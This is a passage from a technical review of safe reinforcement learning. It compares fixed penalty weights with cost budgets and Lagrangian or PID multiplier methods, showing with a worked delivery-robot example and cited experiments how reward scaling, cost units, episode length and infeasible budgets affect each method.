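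A harder test used a simulated humanoid that earns reward for running and pays a penalty for energy use. The researchers trained many policies with different settings and measured the area covered by the best trade-offs between the two, where a larger area is better. Multiplying the penalty by ten also multiplies this area by ten, so a method unaffected by scale should score about ten times higher.

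| | Weighted version | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Penalty × 10 | 26 million | 69 million |

MO-MPO's area grew nearly twelvefold, whereas the weighted version's grew only about fivefold because its policies no longer ran well. The difference was much smaller where the scale was unchanged. With a simulated robot hand that received a "pain" penalty for hitting objects at speed, MO-MPO scored 16.4 for touching a block and 15.4 for turning a dial, compared with 16.2 and 14.4 for the weighted version. It scored lower than the weighted version when a humanoid had to copy recorded human movements. A real robot arm trained with MO-MPO learned to insert a peg and reduce the force on its wrist at the same time, while two weighted versions each concentrated on one objective first. That comparison used only one trained policy per setting.

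Abdolmaleki and colleagues also argue against budgets, since designers often don't know in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need. Designers can set the limits ε_k without knowing this, but the limits don't specify an outcome either. The values of ε_k don't correspond directly to particular weights, and the researchers had to train with many combinations to find a range of trade-offs, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

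### What normalisation cannot detect

Suppose the delivery robot's designer divides each route's reward by the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, a simple substitute for DreamerV3's percentile range. That difference is 5 in the original task, so a normalised weight of 0.2 has the same effect as the tuned weight of λ = 1. The table shows what happens if the designer keeps 0.2 when the task changes.

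| | Original task | Rewards × 10 | Fast route pays 14 | Twice the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of rewards | 5 | 50 | 9 | 5 |
| Resulting weight in reward per contact | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Weights that give the middle route | 0.67 to 3 | 6.67 to 30 | 2 to 3 | 0.33 to 1.5 |
| Route taken | Middle | Middle | Fast | Middle |
| Contacts per trip | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The normalised weight adjusts correctly when every reward grows tenfold. When only the fast route's reward increases, the weight rises to 1.8, but the robot still takes the fast route. When the hazards double, the weight doesn't change, and the robot makes two contacts per trip. Also dividing the cost by its own range would make this worse, because the weight would fall to 0.5, while an average of one contact per trip requires a weight of 1.5.

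Even the tenfold increase may be a problem if the rewards are really worth ten times as much. Suppose one unit of reward is worth a dollar, each contact causes a dollar of damage, and the robot starts carrying parcels worth ten times as much. The fast route now brings in $96 per trip after damage, compared with $79 for the middle route. The normalised weight keeps the robot on the middle route, which costs $17 per trip. As with the doubled hazards, the algorithm would receive the same numbers if only the units had changed, for example from dollars to dimes, and the middle route would then still be the right choice.

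MO-MPO has the same limitation. Suppose the slow route is closed, the robot chooses the fast and middle routes equally often, and both objectives have ε_k = 0.02. The reward objective favours the fast route by about 60 to 40, and the cost objective favours the middle route by the same margin. These cancel out, so the robot still chooses each route half the time and averages 2.5 contacts. If the hazards double, the cost objective's temperature also doubles, so it still favours the middle route by 60 to 40, and the robot now averages five contacts. In a larger task, an objective can influence the policy more in situations where more is at stake, because its limit applies to the average change. But if the danger rises by the same factor in every situation, the temperature rises by that factor too and the policy doesn't change.

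Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, provide some evidence of how much outcomes vary when the same penalty weight is used on different tasks. They tested AUP on four tasks in SafeLife, a game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave unrelated green patterns undisturbed. They tuned the settings on one task, with the penalty weight λ rising to 0.1 during training, and used them on all four. Compared with an agent trained without the penalty, the AUP agent caused 28% as many side effects on the tuned task and about 75%, 63% and 39% as many on the others. On the tuned task, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

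This version of AUP does not divide by SCALE, and the training schedule differed between tasks, so the experiment does not test normalisation itself. It does show that a weight can reduce harm in every task, though not by the same amount in each. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also omits SCALE, but adjusts λ after each decision to keep the rate of harmful outcomes at a chosen target.

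### Normalised safety penalties since 2025

Recent safety methods that normalise their penalties often keep a cost limit as well. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) penalises an action according to the share of the policy's expected cost that comes from similar actions. This share is always between 0 and 1, so multiplying every cost by 10 has almost no effect on it. But the reward is not normalised, so multiplying it by 10 requires a weight ten times larger, as with AUP. A policy with a tenth as many collisions in every situation would also receive nearly the same penalty.

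Kwon and colleagues tested the penalty with two simulated robots on four tasks, with friction, mass and gravity outside the range used in training. It led to fewer violations than the other methods, and adding a filter that blocked unsafe actions reduced them further. But they added the penalty to RCPO, Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, with a cost limit of zero, so the results don't show whether a normalised fixed penalty would be enough by itself.

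*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) standardises the advantages for reward and for each cost, then applies a fixed weight to each cost only when the policy is on course to exceed that cost's limit. The method builds on *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which standardised advantages in the same way for every task. The limits determine how much cost is acceptable, so the weights only have to be large enough to enforce them.

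*Safety Modulation* (2025) multiplies the reward by a safety factor instead of subtracting a penalty. The factor stays close to 1 while the expected cost is well below the limit, reaches 0 at the limit, and quickly becomes negative above it. If every reward is ten times larger, the loss from exceeding the limit is ten times larger too, so the designer has no penalty weight to rescale. The designer still has to choose the limit, which was 25 in the experiments.

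*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two penalty rules, and the results suggest why a limit helps even when the cost is already scaled. The simpler rule made actions less likely in proportion to their predicted cost, while the budget-based rule penalised only the part of that cost that exceeded the remaining budget. With the penalty strength set to 1 for both, the budget-based rule earned a return of 0.769 at a cost of 1.750, compared with 0.633 at a cost of 1.833 for the simpler rule. Reducing the strength to 0.1 without retraining raised the cost by 0.07 under the budget-based rule and by 0.21 under the simpler one. The simpler rule gave up reward unnecessarily because it kept avoiding cost even when plenty of budget remained.

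## Which changes a cost budget survives and which it does not

Tessler and colleagues describe their budget-based algorithm, RCPO, as "reward agnostic", meaning "invariant to scaling of the underlying reward signal". They credit two other constrained algorithms with the same property, but not reward shaping, their term for a penalty with a fixed weight. The claim is provably true of the best policy under a budget. However, some other changes to rewards or costs disrupt a budget while a fixed weight still works.

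### Why the reward scale drops out

If an engineer multiplies every reward by a positive number a, the constrained problem becomes:

maximise aJ_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant a does not change which policies meet the budget, because the condition J_C ≤ d does not depend on reward. It also preserves the ranking of those policies, since aJ_R(π₁) is greater than aJ_R(π₂) exactly when J_R(π₁) is greater than J_R(π₂). The best policy within the budget therefore stays the same. The best weight changes from λ* to aλ*, but the algorithm finds it instead of the designer.

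The proof assumes that the cost stays the same, including how often each policy incurs it. It also assumes that at least one policy meets the budget and that the training algorithm finds the best such policy. Real algorithms may not find it. Stooke and colleagues needed a separate technique to make theirs insensitive to the relative sizes of reward and cost.

A cost budget also survives other changes to the reward if the same policy remains the best one within the budget. When the delivery robot's fast route pays 14 instead of 10, the robot still takes the middle route under a budget of one contact. If the fast route pays 21, however, the best policy takes it on a quarter of trips and the slow route on the rest, for an expected return of 9 against the middle route's 8. The robot's behaviour then changes, even though it still meets the budget on average.

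A cost budget can fail to produce the intended policy if a change to the reward alters the ranking of the compliant policies. If the software clips the reward for every route to 1, the middle and slow routes tie, and the robot may take either. Adding a constant to every step's reward can also change the ranking. If the fast, middle and slow routes take 10, 14 and 20 steps, a bonus of 1 per step raises their returns to 20, 22 and 25. The robot then takes the slow route, even though the budget would allow a contact.

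### Different cost units and more hazards

When the cost units change, the designer must convert the budget. Suppose the software is updated to record 10 points per contact instead of 1, and the designer leaves the budget at 1. The robot may then average only one contact in ten trips, so it takes the middle route once in ten trips and the slow route otherwise, and its expected return falls from 8 to 5.3. If the software instead records 0.1 points per contact, the fast route records only 0.4 points and the robot takes it every time. In both cases, the agent would still be within its budget in the training logs.

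If the number of real hazards doubles, by contrast, the designer can leave the budget at one contact, and the robot meets it by splitting its trips between the middle and slow routes.

Ray and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Safety Gym, where each combination of robot and task has one level with some unsafe elements and another with many more. They used a budget of 25 throughout and compared each agent with an unconstrained PPO agent in the same environment. From the easier level to the harder one, the average return of PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier fell from 35% of the unconstrained agent's to 13%, and that of a similar algorithm, TRPO, fell from 51% to 15%. At both levels, the constrained agents' average excess over the budget was less than 4% of the unconstrained agent's. The budget therefore roughly controlled the cost at both levels, but the agents gave up reward to meet it.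 Some of that loss was avoidable, since the four-legged robot earned almost nothing under a budget and had probably failed to learn to walk safely.

The robot's operator may also find it unacceptable to divide trips between two routes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that random choices raise questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. If the operator insists on a single route, the robot in the more hazardous task must always take the slow one and earn 5.

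### Longer episodes

Suppose the robot makes one delivery per 100-step episode, and the designer then doubles the episode length to 200 steps, which gives it time for two. If it takes the same route for both deliveries, the reward and the number of contacts per episode both double.

| Route used for both deliveries | Reward | Contacts | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Middle | 16 | 2 | 14 |
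| Slow | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At λ = 1, the middle route is still the best because all the scores have doubled, so their order is unchanged. But a budget of one contact per episode is now twice as strict. The robot has to make half its deliveries by the middle route and half by the slow one, for a return of 13 instead of 16. The designer must raise the budget to two contacts to restore the original behaviour.

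Changing the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts relative to the one before, can have the same effect. An agent that touches a hazard on 1% of its steps throughout a 1,000-step episode has a discounted total cost of about 1 when γ = 0.99 and about 6.3 when γ = 0.999. If a designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for some other reason, such as to make the agent plan further ahead, and leaves the budget at 1, the limit becomes more than six times stricter.

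### Budgets stated as rates

A budget per step avoids both problems. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine such budgets with indicator costs. An indicator cost is 1 on any step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 on every other step. Its expected discounted total is:

J_C = Z × P, where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T.

Here P is the probability that the behaviour occurs on a step drawn from the episode, with later steps less likely to be drawn, and T is the index of the last step, counting from zero. Dividing both sides of J_C ≤ d by Z gives P ≤ d/Z, where the new limit d/Z is a rate between 0 and 1. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over all steps in a batch of training data, so early and late steps count equally.

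For the delivery robot, one contact in 100 steps is a rate of 1%. In a 200-step episode, the same rate allows two contacts, so the robot can use the middle route for both deliveries. The budget of 25 in Safety Gym is a rate of 2.5%, because episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost at each step is either 0 or 1.

A rate is also easier to choose before training. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the typical range of costs. With a rate, the designer can directly require an agent to stay out of lava 99% of the time. Girgis and colleagues' recent work on GRPO used the same 1% limit for lava in a grid world and for collisions in a driving simulator, although the two tasks have very different rewards.

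Indicator costs can require a behaviour as well as forbid one. To make a video-game character look at a marker 90% of the time, the designer records a cost of 1 whenever the character looks away and sets the limit at 10%. Changing a penalty into a bonus would be riskier, because the agent might prolong its episodes to collect more of it.

The designer still has to choose what to count. An indicator has the same value for a light touch and a violent crash, so a limit on contacts may need a separate, stricter limit on serious ones. Step length can matter too. If the agent makes decisions twice as often, one that spends 1% of its time in lava still does so on 1% of its steps. But a collision that registers on only one step now makes up half as large a share of all steps, so the same limit allows twice as many collisions per hour.

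An agent can also lower its rate by adding safe steps. Suppose the limit is one contact per 20 steps and the middle route has one contact in 14. The robot can comply by waiting six steps before it sets off, but it still makes the contact. A limit per delivery would prevent this. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of safety during training, the average cost per step, because a long run can average away bad behaviour at the start.

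Regulators of self-driving cars must also choose what to count. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses California's requirement that companies report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Critics object that this figure does not account for how difficult the driving was. A cautious safety driver can also worsen the figure by taking over early, even while preventing collisions.

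### Budgets that average over different situations

The best policy under a budget can also depend on where episodes start. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, including one with a fixed penalty weight, some policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example of a constrained problem with no such policy. The best behaviour in one state depends on how often episodes begin in the other, because the constraint applies to the average over both.

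Suppose the delivery robot makes half its trips in the usual building and half in an empty warehouse, where the fast route causes no contacts. A budget of one contact per trip overall then lets it average two contacts per trip in the usual building, where the best policy takes the fast route one time in three. People in that building would see twice as many contacts per trip as before, even though nothing there has changed. At λ = 1, the robot would take the fast route in the warehouse and the middle route in the usual building, whatever the proportion of trips in each. A designer who prefers a budget can prevent the shift by setting a separate one for each building.

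An agent that meets a cost budget in training is not guaranteed to meet it on a different mix of scenes, such as a harder one. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the limits allowed at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction in at most 1% of scenes each. When tested on a selection of challenging real scenes, the model with separate standardisation of reward and costs broke the three rules in 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1% of them. In synthetic scenes that required it to correct its course, the rates were 14.7%, 17.0% and 10.3%. Some of the excess may come from training that never reached 1%, but the higher rates in the synthetic scenes show how much one policy's violation rate can vary with the situation.

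### When no policy can meet the budget

Suppose building work adds two unavoidable contacts to every route, so the fast, middle and slow routes now involve six, three and two. At λ = 1, their scores are 4, 5 and 3. The robot still takes the middle route, because the extra contacts lower every score by two points. With a budget of one contact, the problem has no solution, because every route exceeds the budget.

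A Lagrangian method does not detect this. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.9, where it settled in the original task, and the step size is again 0.1. The middle route is two contacts over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.2 per update until it passes 3. The robot then switches to the slow route, which is the safest. This route is still one contact over budget, so the multiplier keeps rising by 0.1 per update until the building work ends. If it has reached 100 by then, the robot will need about 970 more updates to bring it back to 3, and will take the slow route unnecessarily in the meantime.

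With neural networks, a multiplier that keeps growing can do more damage. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent under an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then under a feasible one for another 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing, which caused larger and larger changes in the policy. The errors in the agent's value estimates grew out of control and its performance collapsed. When the researchers instead rescaled the weights on the reward and all the constraints so that they always added up to 1, training remained stable. Rescaling still doesn't make the impossible rule feasible, and while that rule is in force the reward may receive almost no weight.

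Another safeguard is to cap the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues prove that their method finds a compliant policy if every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, so an agent that keeps reducing its cost can't get stuck above it. A robot with a torque limit might satisfy this condition, since using no torque always complies. Where the condition fails, they explain, the constraint only discourages costly behaviour, with a strength of at most the cap, λ_max.

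The reward scale matters again when the budget is infeasible and the multiplier has a cap. During the building work, a robot whose multiplier is capped at 100 ends up with a fixed weight of 100 and takes the slow route. If every reward were 100 times larger, the slow route would beat the middle one only at weights above 300, so the robot would take the middle route.

To find out whether a single budget is feasible, a designer can train an agent to minimise the cost and ignore the reward. If the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget, no policy can meet it. But training may not reach that minimum, so an agent that exceeds the budget does not prove the budget infeasible. Several budgets are harder to check together, because each may be feasible alone even if no policy meets them all. For small problems with randomised policies and a common discount factor, the check is a linear program, which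 computers can solve efficiently. If policies cannot randomise, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the check is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

An agent can satisfy a feasible set of budgets without learning its task. In a navigation task with five behavioural limits, Roy and colleagues' agent learned to respect all five but never completed the task. It had learned a simple, compliant routine that it could not easily leave without breaking a limit. When the researchers added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, the agent learned to complete the task while respecting the limits.

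### When a fixed limit is the wrong choice

A budget's insensitivity to reward scale is a drawback if rewards have grown because the task has become more valuable. In the earlier example of parcels worth ten times as much, a fixed weight of one dollar per contact would correctly switch the robot to the fast route, whereas a budget of one contact keeps it on the middle route however valuable the parcels become.

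Knox and colleagues support this way of reading weights. They distinguish rewards that measure outcomes people care about from rewards that only indicate good behaviour, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of a lane. Giving up some of one real outcome for more of another can be an improvement if the weights are correct. For example, when the price of fuel changes, the designer can change the weight on fuel use in proportion, and the car should then drive differently. In principle, every outcome could have a price in the same currency. The US Department of Transportation even puts a price on the risk of death, using a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

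To check whether a collision penalty is a sensible price, Knox and colleagues calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a parked car earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 0.5 for the distance covered minus a penalty of P. If a fraction p of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

p + (1 − p)(0.5 − P) = 0.

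This gives p/(1 − p) = P − 0.5 successful trips for every crash. The car also covers half a trip before the crash, so it drives P trip lengths per collision. With 10-kilometre trips and a penalty of 100, the reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once per 1,000 kilometres. If the reward per trip rises tenfold and the penalty stays the same, the threshold becomes one crash per 100 kilometres.

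Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, one of which came from a racing game and was never meant for real roads. Seven of the nine scored a crash halfway through the trip higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score better than one that stayed parked. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Weights found this way don't measure how bad a crash is relative to the value of the task, and a designer has no reason to trust the behaviour they produce when the task becomes more valuable.

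Ray and colleagues defend budgets for a different reason. They argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is true of a motor that lasts its full life as long as its average torque stays under a limit, but not of contacts that each cause a dollar of damage, because avoiding another contact always saves another dollar. Girgis and colleagues also set a threshold where there was no saturation point. They trained a language model to give short answers to maths problems, with correctness as a constraint, and explained that the threshold was only a training target and did not mean that further correct answers had no value.

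Under a cost budget, the best policy does change when only some trips become more valuable. If half the robot's parcels are worth ten times as much and it must average one contact per trip, the best policy takes the slow route with every ordinary parcel. It can then average two contacts on each valuable trip, which it does by mixing the middle and fast routes. But the budget keeps the total number of contacts fixed, even if the extra reward would justify more.

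A designer can use the multiplier to decide when to reconsider the budget. If parcels are worth ten times as much, a budget of one contact requires a multiplier between 6.67 and 30 dollars per contact. If each contact causes only a dollar of damage, the budget is too strict, and the designer can raise it. If the contacts involve people who have no share in the profits, the designer may want to keep the limit. A designer can also combine penalties and budgets by subtracting the market cost of fuel and repairs from the reward and setting a budget for injuries.

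### What each change requires

The table gives the adjustment each change requires, where d is a limit on total cost per episode. Except in the last row, the aim is to keep the behaviour or the level of cost that the designer originally chose.

| Change | Penalty weight λ | Cost budget d |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward × a | Multiply by a | Keep |
| Every cost × b, through a change of units | Divide by b | Multiply by b |
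| Constant added to every step's reward, fixed episode length | Keep | Keep |
| Constant added to every step's reward, variable episode length | Retune; sometimes no weight works | Changing d may not help; remove the constant |
| One route pays more | Retune; sometimes no weight works | Keep; the mix of routes may change |
| Twice as many real hazards | Retune; a fixed weight may not give the required mix | Keep; the return falls |
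| Episodes twice as long, with twice the reward and cost | Keep | Double, or state it as a rate |
| Different mix of starting situations | Keep | Set a separate budget for each situation |
| Same number of unavoidable contacts added to every route | Keep | Raise to at least the lowest achievable cost |
| Task really worth more, harm unchanged | Keep if λ is the true price of the harm | Raise if the extra value justifies more harm |

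## Reward scale inside the algorithms that enforce a budget

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy under a cost budget, but it can change whether an algorithm finds that policy and how quickly. Most budget methods adjust a multiplier on the cost, and the value it must reach is proportional to the reward scale. With the same settings, an algorithm takes longer to reach that value when rewards are large and can overshoot it when they are small.

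### One budget at three reward scales

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of one contact, the multiplier starts at zero, and the step size η is 0.035. As before, the robot finds the best route for each multiplier before the next update. The fast route is three contacts over budget, so each update adds 0.035 × 3 = 0.105. After seven updates the multiplier is 0.735, which is above 2/3, so the robot switches to the middle route.

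If every reward is ten times larger, the robot switches away from the fast route only when the multiplier passes 6.67. That route still has four contacts, so each update still adds 0.105 to the multiplier, and the switch takes 64 updates. If the designer has capped the multiplier at 5, the robot never switches.

| | Rewards × 0.01 | Original rewards | Rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers that give the middle route | 0.0067 to 0.03 | 0.67 to 3 | 6.67 to 30 |
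| Updates before the robot leaves the fast route | 1 | 7 | 64 |
| Behaviour after that | One fast round, then three slow ones, repeated | Middle route | Middle route |
| Behaviour with a cap of 5 | The same | The same | Fast route permanently |

With rewards a hundred times smaller, the first update raises the multiplier to 0.105, far above the workable range. The robot takes the slow route for three rounds while the multiplier falls back to zero, then takes the fast route again. It averages one contact per trip, as the budget requires, but its average return is 6.25 in the original units instead of 8.

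Dividing the update rule by the reward scale a explains all three columns:

λ/a ← max(0, λ/a + (η/a)(J_C − d)).

Here λ/a is the multiplier's value in terms of the original rewards. Making rewards ten times larger therefore has the same effect as dividing the multiplier's step size, starting value and cap by ten, so a cap of 5 acts like a cap of 0.5 in the original task. To get the same training run, the designer has to multiply all three by a.

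The delay also affects safety during training. Until the robot switches routes, the multiplier equals η times the total excess cost so far, so the robot switches only after that excess reaches a certain level. If each update uses 100 trips, the robot makes 2,100 contacts over budget in the original task and 19,200 with the larger rewards. In a simulator, the extra contacts only take computing time, but a robot learning in a real building would hit things 17,100 more times.

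### How high a cap must be

A standard bound shows how large the best multiplier λ* can be. It requires a policy that stays strictly under budget, such as the slow route. The amount by which this policy is under budget is its slack, ξ. Let V* be the best return within the budget and V the safe policy's return. At λ*, no policy can have a higher Lagrangian score than V*. The safe policy's score is V + λ*ξ, because it earns a credit of λ* for each unit of unused budget. Therefore:

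λ* ≤ (V* − V)/ξ.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this for constrained Markov decision processes in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. For the delivery robot, V* is 8 and the slow route returns 5 with a slack of one contact, so the bound is (8 − 5)/1 = 3, which is the top of the workable range.

A designer rarely knows V* before training, but can replace it with the highest return any policy could earn. No route earns more than 10, so the bound becomes (10 − 5)/1 = 5, which is a sensible cap in the original task. With rewards ten times larger, the same calculation gives 50.

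The bound also grows as the slack shrinks. If the slow route involved 0.9 contacts instead of none, its slack would be 0.1 and the bound would again be 50. A barely achievable budget can therefore require as high a cap as a task with much larger rewards.

Reward scale is easy to miss in the theory because proofs often fix it in advance. Ding and colleagues assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, no return can then exceed 100, and a slack of one unit gives an upper bound of 100 on λ*. If rewards go up to 10, the bound is 1,000. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) restricts the multiplier in its algorithm to a range set by an upper bound on λ* plus a margin, and notes that the structure of a particular problem often allows a tighter bound.

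Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far a policy can exceed the budget if the cap on the multiplier is too low. When the multiplier is stuck at a cap L, the excess is at most Δ/L − ξ, where Δ is the gap between the highest possible return and the safe policy's return. With the larger rewards and a cap of 5, the bound is 50/5 − 1 = 9 contacts. The robot's actual excess is 3, so the bound is loose, but it correctly falls to zero when the cap reaches 50.

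A very large cap is only a partial solution, because it lets the multiplier climb very high while a budget is temporarily impossible to meet. Some software also ignores the cap under certain settings. In the source code of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, one multiplier module applies the designer's cap only if two normalisation options are both off. One option limits the multiplier to 1 instead, and the other, used alone, sets no upper limit.

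### Proportional, integral and derivative control

That module uses PID control, a method that engineers use for thermostats and cruise control. A PID controller compares a measurement with its target and calculates a correction from three terms. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier in 2020, with the cost as the measurement and the budget as the target:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost).

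The constants K_P, K_I and K_D, called gains, set the strength of each term.

The integral term, with gain K_I, adds up past violations. Used alone, it is the ordinary Lagrangian update, with K_I as the step size η. It reacts late because the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling, and peaks only when the cost returns to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cycle repeats.

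The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost meets the budget, which damps these swings. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even under budget, so it can slow the rise before a violation. Stooke and colleagues ignore falling costs in this term so that it never holds back an improvement. The other two terms are zero at the right policy, so the integral term is still needed to supply λ*.

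In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons while avoiding hazards. With integral control alone, the cost swung above and below its limit throughout training. Adding a proportional term damped the swings at all four limits tested, from 50 to 200, and adding a derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

Raising the integral gain K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 also removed the swings, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot's long-term return fell. A designer therefore can't prepare for large rewards simply by choosing a very large step size.

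PID control does not remove the effect of reward scale. Suppose the delivery robot's controller has K_I = 0.035 and K_P = 0.2. On the fast route, the proportional term adds 0.6 to the multiplier, so the multiplier is 0.705 after one update and the robot tries the middle route. With rewards ten times larger, the proportional term still adds only 0.6, so the robot first leaves the fast route after 58 updates.

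### The first direct test

Scaling rewards by ρ scales the optimal multiplier λ* by the same factor, but the controller calculates the multiplier from costs, which stay the same. Stooke and colleagues point out that the designer must therefore scale the multiplier's starting value and all three controller gains by ρ to get the same training run.

They tested this in Safety Gym by multiplying rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals with a cost limit of 25. The controller used K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1 at every scale. Costs, returns and multipliers changed very differently over training at the three scales. With rewards multiplied by 10, training proceeded as if the gains were ten times smaller, and the multiplier had not reached its full value when training ended.

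Further runs, using integral control only, confirmed the rule by scaling K_I in proportion to the rewards. In PointGoal1 and in a harder task with a four-legged robot, training looked the same when K_I was 0.001 for rewards multiplied by 0.1, 0.01 for the original rewards and 0.1 for rewards multiplied by 10.

The researchers then changed the policy update so that the same gains would work at every scale. Let ∇J_R be the reward gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest, and ∇J_C the corresponding gradient for cost. The lengths of these gradients, written with double bars, measure how strongly each one pulls on the policy. The repair multiplies the cost gradient by their ratio, w:

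w = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

update direction = (1 − u)∇J_R − u w ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, reward and cost now influence the update equally. If every reward is ten times larger, ∇J_R and w both grow tenfold, so the update is ten times longer but points in the same direction. Many training methods cancel such a common factor.

The repair also makes the best multiplier predictable. When training has settled at a policy that just meets its budget, the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient cancel, so ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C in the original problem. The ratio w then equals λ*, so the best adjusted multiplier is 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore suggest starting it at 1, although they started from 0 in their experiments.

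With the repair, the training curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales, both in PointGoal1 and with the four-legged robot. Another ratio, based on how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each move the policy, also worked but gave less uniform results. The evidence is from two Safety Gym tasks, and the experiment multiplied every reward by a constant instead of changing what the agent had to do.

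Dividing by gradient lengths has some of the drawbacks of dividing by a standard deviation. If violations become rare, the cost gradient may be small and mostly noise, and a large w would magnify it. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the ratio over successive updates, which should help. The controller also still depends on the cost units. If the software records ten points per contact instead of one, and the designer converts the budget to match, the measured excess is ten times larger, so the gains must be ten times smaller.

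But this kind of normalisation is safer with a budget than with a fixed weight. When the hazards doubled in the earlier example, a fixed normalised weight let the robot make twice as many contacts. A multiplier keeps changing until the cost meets the budget, so an imperfect ratio mainly affects how quickly and smoothly that happens.

Two simpler changes help less. Stooke and colleagues also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from causing huge updates but leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. The controller could instead adjust the share u directly, an option they left for later work. For the delivery robot, the middle route needs a share between 0.40 and 0.75 in the original task and between 0.87 and 0.97 with rewards ten times larger. With steps of 0.105, the robot would leave the fast route after 4 updates instead of 7 in the original task,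 and after 9 instead of 64 with the larger rewards. But the range narrows as rewards grow. With rewards a hundred times larger, it is only about 0.01 wide, so the share would jump across it, and the robot would alternate between the fast and slow routes and average two contacts.

### Multiplier updates in 2026

Recent methods mostly try to make the multiplier respond sooner or more smoothly. Yu and colleagues start from the case where an algorithm holds the policy fixed and solves for the multiplier exactly. If the policy's expected cost is c and the budget is d, the multiplier λ should minimise λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. The minimum is therefore at zero if the policy is under budget and at the cap if it is over budget, however small the difference. If c equals d, all values of λ are equally good.

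With a cap of 5, this exact response would make the delivery robot alternate between routes, with an average of two contacts. The fast route would set the multiplier to 5, sending the robot to the slow route, which would set the multiplier to 0 and send it back. With rewards ten times larger, a multiplier of 5 would be too small to move the robot off the fast route. The ordinary update avoids these jumps by taking small steps, which is why its speed matters.

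Yu and colleagues' method, SDLA, replaces the jump with a smooth response. After each batch of episodes, it chooses the multiplier that minimises:

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β).

R and C are the return and total cost of one episode, E is an average over episodes, and τ and β are settings. The last term discourages large multipliers, so the multiplier grows gradually with the cost. The first term gives more weight to the costs of episodes with high penalised returns. SDLA adds this weighted cost to the ordinary average, so it can start penalising before the policy goes over budget. If all episodes have the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the budget.

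In six Doom tasks at three difficulty levels each, SDLA was the only one of seven methods to meet the cost budget in all 18 settings. It also had the highest reward among the methods that met the budget. On a simulated four-legged robot with a speed-related cost, it exceeded the budget in 6.7% of recorded updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO with an ordinary multiplier.

SDLA's formula still depends on reward scale. If rewards and the multiplier both grow by a factor a, the terms stay in balance only if τ and β also grow by a, and the cap must grow by a too. If two episodes' penalised returns differ by 10 and τ = 1, the better episode gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. If rewards and the multiplier are both ten times smaller, it gets only 2.7 times the weight at the same τ.

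The setting β matters more for safety. If every trip on a route has the same cost c, the formula gives λ = β(2c − d). At the default β = 0.1, the multiplier on the fast route is 0.7. In the original task, this is just enough to make the delivery robot leave that route, but the multiplier then drops to 0.1 and the robot returns. With rewards ten times larger, the multiplier stays at 0.7 because SDLA does not accumulate past violations as the ordinary update does, so the robot never leaves the fast route. Yu and colleagues' convergence proof does not cover this example because it requires an entropy bonus that makes the policy change gradually. But their upper bound on the remaining violation, Δ/(βξ) when the cap is high enough, also grows in proportion to the rewards.

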